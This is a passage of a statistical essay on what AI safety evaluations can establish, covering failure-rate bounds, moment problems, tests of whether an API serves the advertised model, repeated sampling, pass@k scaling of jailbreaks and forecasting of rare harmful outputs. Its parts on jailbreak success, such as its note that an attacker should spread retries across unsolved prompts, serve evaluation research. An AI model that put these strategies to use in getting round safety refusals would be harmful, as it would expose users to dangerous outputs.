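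Measuring severity is of limited help. Van Eekelen shows that if we know only a quantity's mean and standard deviation, its average among cases above a threshold can be arbitrarily large whenever the threshold is at or above the mean. This is because a distribution can put a tiny probability on an enormous value, and that value can grow as its probability shrinks. A limit on the overall average does restrict how often severe damage occurs. If the true average damage is at most $1 per interaction, Markov's inequality implies that at most one interaction in a million causes damage of $1 million or more. But the true average is hard to establish from a finite sample, which may contain none of the rare events that dominate it.

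### Sampling error and the rule of three

Certificates still work when the evaluator has a range for each statistic instead of an exact value. The evaluator uses the upper end of the range for test functions with positive weights and the lower end for those with negative weights. The harmless response rate is 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 6.06%. This raises the limit on the failure rate in any one of seven equally common languages from 37% to 42%.

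The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If a certificate uses 50 such intervals, a few will probably miss their true values. Calculating each interval at the 99.9% level is enough to be 95% confident that all 50 contain their true values, but it makes the intervals wider.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval for any test function with values between 0 and 1. The average of n independent results exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²) (Moucer, Taylor and Bach, 2024, *Constructive approaches to concentration inequalities with independent random variables*). The same limit applies to the probability that the average falls short by t or more. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence in one direction, t is about 3.9 percentage points.

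A much tighter limit is available when the tests show no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 0.3%. This "rule of three" is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial probabilities. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies it to a system that turns plain English into a formal modelling language. The system produced valid output in all 604 test cases, so its failure rate on such cases is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

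The lower limit is zero in these cases. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious weakness of Clopper-Pearson intervals for language models, because harmful outputs may be possible but too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. If a sample contains no harmful outputs, an evaluator can't tell whether the model would produce one in a million attempts or never.

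Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change one's beliefs in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of nearly 14. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result lowers those odds by only 23%. Even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds of the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half that.

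A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer one. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would in a test to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. These success rates are hypothetical, and an evaluator would have to establish them before relying on the result.

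Where the evaluator tests matters just as much for small groups. If 3,000 interactions drawn at random from all traffic show no failures, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 0.1%, which allows a rate of 5% in a group that makes up 2% of the traffic. Analysing the group separately doesn't lower that 5%, because the sample contains only about 60 of its interactions and 3/60 is also 5%. If the evaluator instead runs all 3,000 tests on the group and sees no failures, the group's limit is 0.1%, but the tests provide no information about anyone else.

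## Would an infinite list of statistics be enough?

When a quantity has infinitely many possible values, no finite list of averages determines its distribution unless the averages are extreme. An infinite list sometimes does, depending on how large the quantity can get and which test functions the evaluator averages.

### All the powers of a bounded number

The classical problems assume that we know the average of every power (x, x², x³ and so on) of a random number x. In the *Hausdorff problem* the number lies in a bounded interval, in the *Stieltjes problem* it can be any number from zero upwards, and in the *Hamburger problem* it can be any real number. Stieltjes solved his version in 1894, and the other two followed around 1920.

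On a bounded interval, the moments determine the distribution. This follows from Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval to within any chosen tolerance. If two distributions have the same moments, every polynomial has the same average under both, because that average is a weighted sum of moments. A continuous function's averages under the two distributions can then differ by at most twice the tolerance, and since the tolerance can be as small as we like, they must be equal. The probability of a range of values is the limit of the averages of continuous functions that equal 1 on the range and drop to 0 ever more steeply outside it, so the two distributions also give every range the same probability.

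Two distributions converge slowly as more of their moments match. *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* (2016) measures the gap between them by the average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other. If two distributions over numbers between −1 and 1 have the same first k moments, the gap is at most a constant divided by k. For every even k, there are also two distributions over this range that agree on the first k − 2 moments but are more than 1/(2k) apart, so 18 matching moments can leave a gap of more than 0.025.

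Small errors in the moments are a far bigger problem. To recover a distribution to within about 1/k, each moment must be accurate to within about 1/2ᵏ, according to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024). For k = 20 that is one part in a million, which would take around a trillion samples. A longer list doesn't help, because *Moments, Random Walks, and Limits for Spectrum Approximation* (2023) proves that exponential accuracy is necessary even with estimates of all the moments. The difficulty comes from using powers as test functions. An evaluator with 10,000 individual scores can plot them instead, and the histogram will differ from the true distribution by at most 0.01 on average.

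### The lognormal counterexample

On a half-line, even exact knowledge of every moment may not be enough. Suppose the cost x of a model's tasks, in dollars, is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is

f(x) = exp(−(ln x)²/2) / (x√(2π)) for x > 0.

Schmüdgen reproduces Stieltjes's discovery that other distributions have the same moments. One of them has the density

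g(x) = f(x) [1 + sin(2π ln x)],

which is never negative because the sine is never below −1. We can check that the sine term changes no moment. With y = ln x, it adds

(1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(ny − y²/2) sin(2πy) dy

to the nth moment. The exponent equals n²/2 − (y − n)²/2, so substituting t = y − n gives

(exp(n²/2)/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) sin(2π(t + n)) dt.

Since n is a whole number, sin(2π(t + n)) equals sin(2πt). Replacing t by −t flips the sign of the sine and leaves exp(−t²/2) unchanged, so the two halves of the integral cancel. The case n = 0 confirms that the total probability is still 1.

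The two distributions are quite different. Under f, 19% of tasks cost between $1 and $1.65, and under g, 31% do.

Weierstrass's argument fails here because every non-constant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity as x grows, so it can't stay close to a bounded function everywhere. High moments also depend on values too rare to observe in practice. About 95% of the tenth moment of f comes from costs between roughly $3,000 and $163,000, but fewer than one task in a quadrillion costs more than $3,000.

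### Carleman's and Krein's conditions

Write sₙ for the average of xⁿ. Carleman proved that the moments determine a distribution on the whole line if

s₂^(−1/2) + s₄^(−1/4) + s₆^(−1/6) + … = ∞.

On the half-line, the moments determine the distribution if the sum of sₙ^(−1/(2n)) over n is infinite. Both conditions hold when the moments don't grow too fast. The half-line condition holds, for example, if exp(ε√x) has a finite average for some positive ε. It fails for the lognormal, whose moments are sₙ = exp(n²/2), because the terms are then exp(−n/4) and add up to about 3.5.

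Failing Carleman's condition does not by itself prove that a second distribution exists. *Non-classical Tauberian and Abelian type criteria for the moment problem* (2018) shows that the condition is also necessary, but only under additional assumptions. Krein's condition works in the other direction. If a distribution on the whole line has finite moments and a density f, and

∫ −ln f(x) / (1 + x²) dx < ∞,

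then other distributions share its moments. For the half-line, the denominator is (1 + x)√x. The lognormal density meets this condition, since −ln f(x) grows only about as fast as (ln x)²/2.

Together, the two conditions settle many practical cases. For a density on the half-line proportional to exp(−x^α), the moments determine the distribution if α is at least ½, but not if it is smaller. They therefore determine an exponential distribution of waiting times, where α = 1, but not one with a much heavier tail.

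Rates, graded scores and stated confidences are bounded, and so is the probability that a model fails on a particular prompt. Costs, financial losses and the lengths of an agent's runs may have heavy tails. Some tails are so heavy that only the first few moments are finite. For example, if the chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x², the second moment (the average squared loss) is already infinite.

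If a heavy-tailed quantity is capped, its moments determine its distribution, but they still aren't useful in practice. Suppose a developer stops every run at one million tokens. The lower bound in *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* implies that two distributions of run length can agree on 2,498 moments and still be more than 100 tokens apart. Reporting the shares of runs longer than 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens is much more practical. These shares are averages of bounded test functions, so a few extremely long runs cannot distort them. The shares for all possible thresholds determine any distribution of numbers.

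### Test families for text

A *test family* is the collection of test functions an evaluator may use. It determines a distribution if no two distributions have the same average for every function in the family. The powers of x form one test family and the thresholds form another. Changing the family can restore uniqueness. *Distributional Statistical Models* (2026) finds that ordinary moments do not determine the lognormal, but moments weighted by a bell-shaped function do. Some weights that fall off more slowly do not restore uniqueness in general.

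A language model's responses are texts, which can't be raised to powers. One family of test functions that does pin down the policy has a function for every possible text, equal to 1 if the response is exactly that text and 0 otherwise. Other infinite families miss a great deal. For example, the powers of a response's length don't capture its wording.

A *kernel* is a function k(y, z) that scores how similar two responses are. Fixing z gives a test function of y, so a kernel automatically gives a family of test functions for text, one for each z. (The scores must also satisfy Σ wᵢwⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) ≥ 0 for any responses and weights.) A kernel is *characteristic* if the averages of these functions determine the distribution of responses. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu, 2010) relates this property to a kernel's ability to approximate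 arbitrary functions.

The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, combines all these comparisons into one number. If y and y′ are independent responses from policy P, and z and z′ are independent responses from policy Q to the same prompt, then

MMD² = E k(y, y′) + E k(z, z′) − 2 E k(y, z),

where E denotes an average. This is large when responses from the same policy resemble each other more than responses from different policies do. With a characteristic kernel, it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

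A single number, MMD², can replace an infinite list of statistics because it is not linear in the policy and its lowest possible value is zero. If k is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, MMD² equals Σ (P(y) − Q(y))², which is zero only if P and Q give every text the same probability. A small positive value is weaker evidence that P and Q are similar. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, 2009) points out that distributions can have a small MMD when they differ only in rapidly alternating detail.

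### Is this the advertised model?

The MMD can be used to check whether a company is serving the model it claims to. Many companies offer access to the same open model through an API, an interface that returns only responses. A provider could save money by compressing the model or substituting a cheaper one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect responses from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then estimate the MMD between the two samples. They compare this estimate with the values they get when both samples come from the trusted copy.

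They tried several kernels on sets of 25 Wikipedia excerpts for the model to continue for up to 50 tokens. The best, a simple kernel based on *Hamming distance*, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. With ten samples per prompt, its median *power* (the probability that a test detects a difference that exists) was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models.

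This kernel isn't characteristic, because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. If one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", their Hamming MMD is exactly zero, though they never give the same answer. The exact-match kernel would separate them, but for longer responses it is nearly useless in small samples because no text occurs twice. The Hamming kernel's weakness showed up in one comparison, between 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the same weights, where the Hamming test improved slowly while other tests eventually reached full power.

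In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, and the MMD was only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming tasks.

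Resellers without a documented link to the original developer seem to be a bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three such services with fingerprinting, which matches responses to those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. A reseller that passes these checks could still serve a different model next week.

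### Equality can be too strict

A test of exact equality detects harmless differences as well as important ones. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found that the Hamming test always flagged one provider's version of Mistral 7B. The provider's API had dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged it only 21% of the time.

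Their own ranking test gives each response one score, based on how highly the trusted model ranks the chosen tokens, and checks whether the API's scores are typical of that model. It usually had more power than the MMD for the same number of requests, but neither method reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Any policy with the right distribution of scores would also pass the ranking test.

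Honest providers also differ in their sampling settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint matches any of a range of legitimate configurations. In its evaluation, with thresholds high enough to pass all of these configurations, the Hamming and ranking tests had zero power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The paper's own method adjusts for an overall shift in how surprising the responses are, then counts those still highly atypical of the advertised model. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings, and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it detected no substitution even with 400 requests.

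An evaluator who does want to detect every small change can do so much better by choosing prompts carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, where the model picks the top token, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Three samples on each of five such prompts separated changed models from unchanged ones much better than an MMD test of equal cost. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 commercial endpoints changed persistently. The method doesn't show whether the changes it detects matter.

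### Uniqueness does not limit the number of samples

With a characteristic kernel, the power of an MMD test approaches 100% against any fixed difference as the number of samples grows. *Bayesian Learning of Kernel Embeddings* (2016) calls this consistency against all alternatives. Because this is a result about the limit, we can't use it to work out how many samples are enough.

*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) reports that checking whether an unknown distribution over n outcomes equals a known one or differs from it by at least ε takes on the order of √n/ε² samples in the worst case. The difference between two distributions is measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, that is around 30,000 samples for a one-token answer and around 10¹²⁷ for a 50-token answer. The problem is harder still if the test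 must tolerate small differences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses a tolerant test, and the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of outcomes.

Real models concentrate on far fewer texts than the vocabulary allows, which is why practical tests work. But when Gao and colleagues lengthened the responses from 1 to 50 tokens without adding samples, the classical tests' power collapsed, while the Hamming test's power fell less. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) had already shown in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that kernel tests lose power as the dimension grows, in comparisons where the true difference doesn't grow with it.

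*Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) shows that, for data with p coordinates and under certain technical conditions, an MMD test with far fewer than p^1.5 samples can detect differences only in the first two moments. Detecting differences beyond the fourth moment takes at least on the order of p^3.5 samples. With 1,000 coordinates, these thresholds are about 30,000 and 30 billion samples. A kernel that in principle compares every moment may therefore compare only means, variances and correlations in practice.

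No kernel helps detect behaviour too rare to appear in the sample. If a modified model differs from the original in only one response in 10,000, a test with 250 samples and a 5% false alarm rate can detect the modification at most about 7.5% of the time.

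## What do repeated samples of the same prompt reveal?

The *per-prompt failure rate* is the probability that a model fails on a given prompt. An evaluator who sends each prompt once learns only the average of these rates. Sending each prompt several times also shows how much the rates differ between prompts. Since a rate lies between 0 and 1, all its moments together would determine its distribution across prompts, but each additional sample per prompt supplies only one more moment.

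### What a second sample adds

Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts in a test when each is sent once. Every prompt may fail 1% of the time, or 1% of prompts may always fail and the rest never. One sample per prompt can't separate these cases, however many prompts the test contains, because a randomly chosen prompt produces a failure with probability 1% either way. Two samples per prompt can separate them, because both samples would fail on 0.01% of prompts in the first case and 1% in the second. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the evaluator would probably see no double failures in the first case and would expect about ten in the second.

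Retrying reveals the difference between the two models. After 100 attempts at every prompt, an attacker would have succeeded at least once on 63% of prompts against the even model, but still on only 1% against the concentrated one. Blocking a few prompts could repair the concentrated model but would do almost nothing for the even one.

Two independent samples of a prompt with failure rate p both fail with probability p², so the expected share of double failures is the second moment of p across prompts. Unlike an ordinary summary statistic, this share is not linear in the probabilities of single responses, so it can separate policies that have the same refusal rate. Of the two models described earlier with a refusal rate of 95.05%, one is equally random on all 1,000 prompts and the other is random on only one. Two samples disagree on 9.4% of prompts for the first model and on 0.05% for the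 second.

The average of p² is at least the square of the average of p, with equality only if all prompts have the same rate. It is at most the average of p, with equality only if every rate is 0 or 1. The even and concentrated models lie at these two extremes, so two exact moments determine each of them completely. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) give a similar example with coins in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If you flip each of many coins twice, and about a quarter of them land heads both times and a quarter tails both times, nearly all the coins must be close to fair.

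Repetition has a cost, however. With N prompts and t samples of each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(Nt),

where E denotes an average over prompts. For a fixed total of Nt responses, the second term stays the same and the first grows with t. An evaluator who wants only the average should therefore use a new prompt every time. Against the concentrated model, ten samples of each prompt reveal no more about the average than one.

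### One more moment per sample

If a prompt has failure rate p, then t independent samples contain exactly k failures with probability

C(t, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵗ⁻ᵏ,

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the t samples. The expected share of prompts with k failures is the average of this expression. Multiplying out the brackets gives a polynomial in p of degree t, so the average depends only on the first t moments of p. If two distributions of failure rates have the same first t moments, they produce every possible test result with the same probability. No analysis of t samples per prompt can tell them apart, even with infinitely many prompts.

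An evaluator can estimate all t of these moments. If X of a prompt's t samples fail, then C(X, k)/C(t, k) is the share of groups of k samples that all failed. Averaging this share over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the kth moment. For example, a prompt with three failures in four samples contributes ½ to the estimate of the second moment, because three of the six pairs consist of two failures.

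To see what the higher moments add, suppose a model's failure rate p is 0.25 on half the prompts and 0.75 on the other half. A second model never fails on an eighth of the prompts, fails half the time on three quarters of them, and always fails on the remaining eighth. For both models, p averages 0.5, p² averages 0.3125 and p³ averages 0.21875, so three samples per prompt can't distinguish them. But a user who keeps retrying will eventually get a good response to any prompt from the first model, and never will on an eighth of the prompts from the second.

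A fourth sample reveals the difference:

| Failures in four samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rate model | 16.0% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 23.4% | 16.0% |
| Three-rate model | 17.2% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 17.2% |

All four samples fail on 16.0% of prompts for one model and 17.2% for the other, a difference that is hard to detect in a small test. The models differ more in the share of prompts with exactly two failures. Measuring that share on about 400 prompts is enough to tell them apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

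An evaluator who knows there are only a few different rates needs fewer samples. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites Blischke's 1964 result that m different rates can be identified if and only if there are at least 2m − 1 samples per prompt. This is also the number of unknowns, m rates plus m − 1 free shares. If the evaluator knows there are only two rates, three samples per prompt would identify rates of 0.25 and 0.75.

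*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same condition to language models that grade or classify texts. With yes-or-no labels, the grader outputs yes at one rate when the true label is yes and at another when it is no. Three judgments of each text are enough to determine both rates without knowing any true labels, provided that the grader is better than chance and its repeated judgments are independent given the true label. The result also assumes that all texts with the same true label are equally hard to judge, which they seldom are.

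### How slowly the gap closes

Tian and colleagues also asked how well t samples per prompt can recover the distribution of rates without any assumption about its shape. They again measure error as the average distance that probability has to move. For n prompts, their method's error is, with high probability, at most π/t plus a sampling term that scales roughly as 3ᵗ/√n. The π/t term arises because polynomials of degree t can approximate other functions only to limited accuracy. The 3ᵗ factor arises because those polynomials can have very large coefficients, which multiply any error in the estimated moments.

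They also prove that every method has an expected error above 1/(4t) on some distribution, no matter how many prompts the test has. Two distributions can share their first t moments and still be more than 1/(2t) apart, so any estimate must be at least half that distance from one of them.

With ten samples per prompt, this limit is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error of 1 point takes more than 25 samples per prompt, and 0.1 points takes more than 250. Lowering the limit requires more samples per prompt, not more prompts. But each extra sample triples the 3ᵗ factor in the sampling term, so the number of prompts has to grow about ninefold to compensate. Taken literally, the bound requires around 600 trillion prompts to reduce the sampling term to 0.1 at t = 10.

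Real distributions can be much easier to estimate than the worst case. Tian and colleagues estimated the distribution of late-departure rates across 25,156 flights, using at most ten records per flight. Their estimate was very close to the distribution calculated from all the records, at least 50 per flight.

The problem goes back to the 1960s, when the psychometrician F. M. Lord wanted to infer the spread of ability among people who had each answered only a few test questions. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, analyse a standard solution, choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. With t samples from each of N prompts, the error of this method falls like 1/t as long as t is at most about log N, and like 1/√(t log N) over a range beyond that. No method can improve on these rates by more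 than a constant factor. In the second range, quadrupling the samples per prompt halves the error, but going from a thousand prompts to a million reduces it only by a factor of about 1.4. A histogram of the observed failure fractions has a larger error, of order 1/√t even with infinitely many prompts, because chance makes the observed fractions more spread out than the true rates.

A small error by this measure can still matter in practice. A model that fails one time in 1,000 on every prompt is only 0.001 away from one that never fails, but it would produce about 1,000 failures in a million requests.

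### Why many attempts depend on the smallest rates

Small rates become visible when people make many attempts. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the model solves a task with probability q per attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − q)ᵏ].

The failure rate on a task is 1 − q, so pass@k is one minus the kth moment of the failure rate. The values of pass@1, pass@2 and so on therefore give the successive moments of that rate. In jailbreak tests, "success" means that the attack works, so q is the model's per-prompt failure rate in the safety sense.

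Researchers had noticed that, for many sets of mathematics problems and jailbreaks, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls like a power of k. This is odd because the chance that a task with success rate q is still unsolved, (1 − q)ᵏ, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by the distribution of q across tasks. For large k, (1 − q)ᵏ is close to zero unless q is around 1/k or smaller, so the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with extremely low success rates. If the density of q near zero is approximately Cq^(b−1), the unsolved share approaches CΓ(b)k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, a generalisation of the factorial. Under mild conditions, a power-law tail also implies a density of this form.

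For example, if q is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so 1% of prompts remain unsolved after 99 attempts. If q were 0.5 for every prompt, which gives the same average, the share after 99 attempts would be less than one in 10²⁹. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain why Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of very resistant prompts, and the unsolved share fell faster than any power law.

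Rates near zero are also the hardest to measure. A hundred failed attempts can't distinguish an attack that never works from one that works 0.1% of the time, but 10,000 almost certainly could. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) points out that the usual unbiased estimate of pass@k exists only if there are at least k samples per task. With fewer samples, a forecast has to assume a shape for the distribution of q.

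Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and use more of their samples on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were closer than earlier methods' to the values they measured with 10,000 samples per task. Forecasting by extending a straight line from the early part of a pass@k curve is riskier. If the unsolved share is the sum of a large term that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly, a short test will mainly show the large term, even though the small one determines the results after many attempts. Forecasts from a beta distribution can also be wrong, because the data can't confirm its shape at success rates too low to appear in the samples.

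If the exponent b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a task is infinite. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *More Bang for the Buck* that this is the more common case for language models. They prove that the best way to solve many tasks on a fixed budget is to try each unsolved task once before retrying any. An attacker who wants to break as many prompts as possible should do the same.

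### How stable are refusals?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words). Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label, with an average of 25%. The average drops to 18% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11% if it counts as refusal.

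These percentages depend on the number of samples. If every prompt had a 1% chance of compliance, 20 samples would give mixed labels on 18% of prompts. But almost no prompts would then have five or more labels that differed from the majority, and Larsen found that much disagreement on 7% to 12% of prompts. The instability is therefore concentrated on certain prompts. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Five or more labels differed from the majority on 89% of them, and on none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

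Each temperature is a separate policy, so pooling all 20 responses mixes chance with real differences between policies. At the highest temperature, the five samples received mixed labels on 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, this happened on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes some of this to rounding differences in the hardware and some to the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the grader still gave those responses differing labels on nine of them.

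For Llama 3.1 8B at the highest temperature, a single sample agreed with the majority label of five samples 90% of the time. Larsen recommends taking more samples to get the majority label right, but that label is a poor measure of safety because a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in five would still count as refused. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two. That median excludes most prompts with much lower compliance rates, because 20 samples of such a prompt rarely include a full compliance.

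Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues that deeper sampling reveals differences between models that ordinary benchmarks hide. Across 100 samples of each of 90 prompts at temperature zero, Google's small model Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful responses or failed to refuse 19.5% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did so 1.7% of the time. But these are average failure rates, and sampling enough prompts once each would have revealed the same gap. Broadwater also found that, for all four models tested, the share of prompts without any failure was lower with 100 samples than with three, as we should expect of any model that fails occasionally on some prompts.

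### Consistent on one wording, not on the next

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They sampled each question six times and estimated how often four attempts would all succeed and how often at least one would. These estimates depend on the fourth moments of the success and failure rates. The table compares them with the values each model would have if its success rate were the same on every question.

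| Model | One attempt succeeds | All four succeed | All four, if rates were equal | At least one of four succeeds | At least one, if rates were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22.3% | 83.6% | 99.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra always failed on 2.2% of questions and never on the others, all three of its measured values would be 97.8%. They are close to that, so its failures are concentrated on particular questions, and retrying the same question would rarely help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is further from both extremes, and a few retries would raise its score considerably.

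A model that answers one question consistently can still fail a small variation of it. The questions come in families of four that test the same ability but differ in details such as names or layout. GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated chance of getting all 16 attempts in a family right, four on each question, was 92.4% on average. Its chance of getting all four attempts at a single question right was about 97.5%, so if failures on different questions were independent, the figure for a family would be about 0.975⁴, or 90.4%. The two figures are close, so failing one question only weakly predicts failing the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions.

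A model can therefore be almost deterministic on each exact wording and still seem erratic to users who phrase the same request differently. Repeating a prompt word for word measures only the randomness in the model's sampling. The failure rates shouldn't be taken as typical, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

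A test with a thousand prompts may show no failures even if the model would fail many times in a month of public use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from per-prompt failure rates. A model that refuses 1,000 requests for a dangerous recipe may have a one-in-a-billion probability of complying with some of them and a one-in-a-hundred probability with others. The highest of these probabilities indicate what to expect from a larger number of requests.

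In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues picked one specific harmful text for each dangerous substance and calculated its probability from the model's token probabilities, in a single pass through the network, instead of estimating the rates by repeated sampling. This avoids the limit of t moments because it gives the exact probability of that text on each tested prompt. However, it leaves out many other texts that would be just as harmful.

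Let Q(n) be the failure rate that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples, suggests that −log Q(n) often falls like a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest rates in the evaluation and extrapolate to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when n grows tenfold, so the method predicts that one query in 10,000 has a rate above 10⁻² and one in 100,000 has a rate above about 10⁻¹.

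In tests on chemical and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. They also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, this time sampling each query 100 to 500 times. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed one half.

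The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method can also fail when the distribution stays the same. If one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a failure, an evaluation with 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing it, and the failure rates on the other queries might not show that the problem exists.

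Other methods make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a single prompt using *importance sampling*. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and weights each response by how likely it is under the original model relative to the unsafe one. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. This can give a precise estimate with far fewer samples, as long as the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful responses as the original.

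*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often extremely long or repetitive responses occur across many prompts. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of responses exceed a certain length, a tenth of those exceed a greater length, and so on, six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations and needs no access to the model's internals. But it generates prompts from random numbers, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with how it did this. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

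## What does good calibration leave open?

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events it gives a 60% probability happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Developers measure calibration because users need to know how far to trust a model's stated confidence. But forecasters who differ greatly in what they know can all be perfectly calibrated.

### One equation for each stated probability

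Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions with known answers. Let y(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no, and let the model reply to each question with a probability of yes. The model is perfectly calibrated if

Σ D(x) π(v | x) (y(x) − v) = 0 for every probability v it can state,

where the sum runs over all questions. The test function for v equals y(x) − v when the model states v and 0 otherwise. Like the signed gaps described earlier, these averages are linear in the policy. Grouping the stated probabilities into bins leaves one equation per bin, which is a weaker requirement because errors within a bin can cancel.

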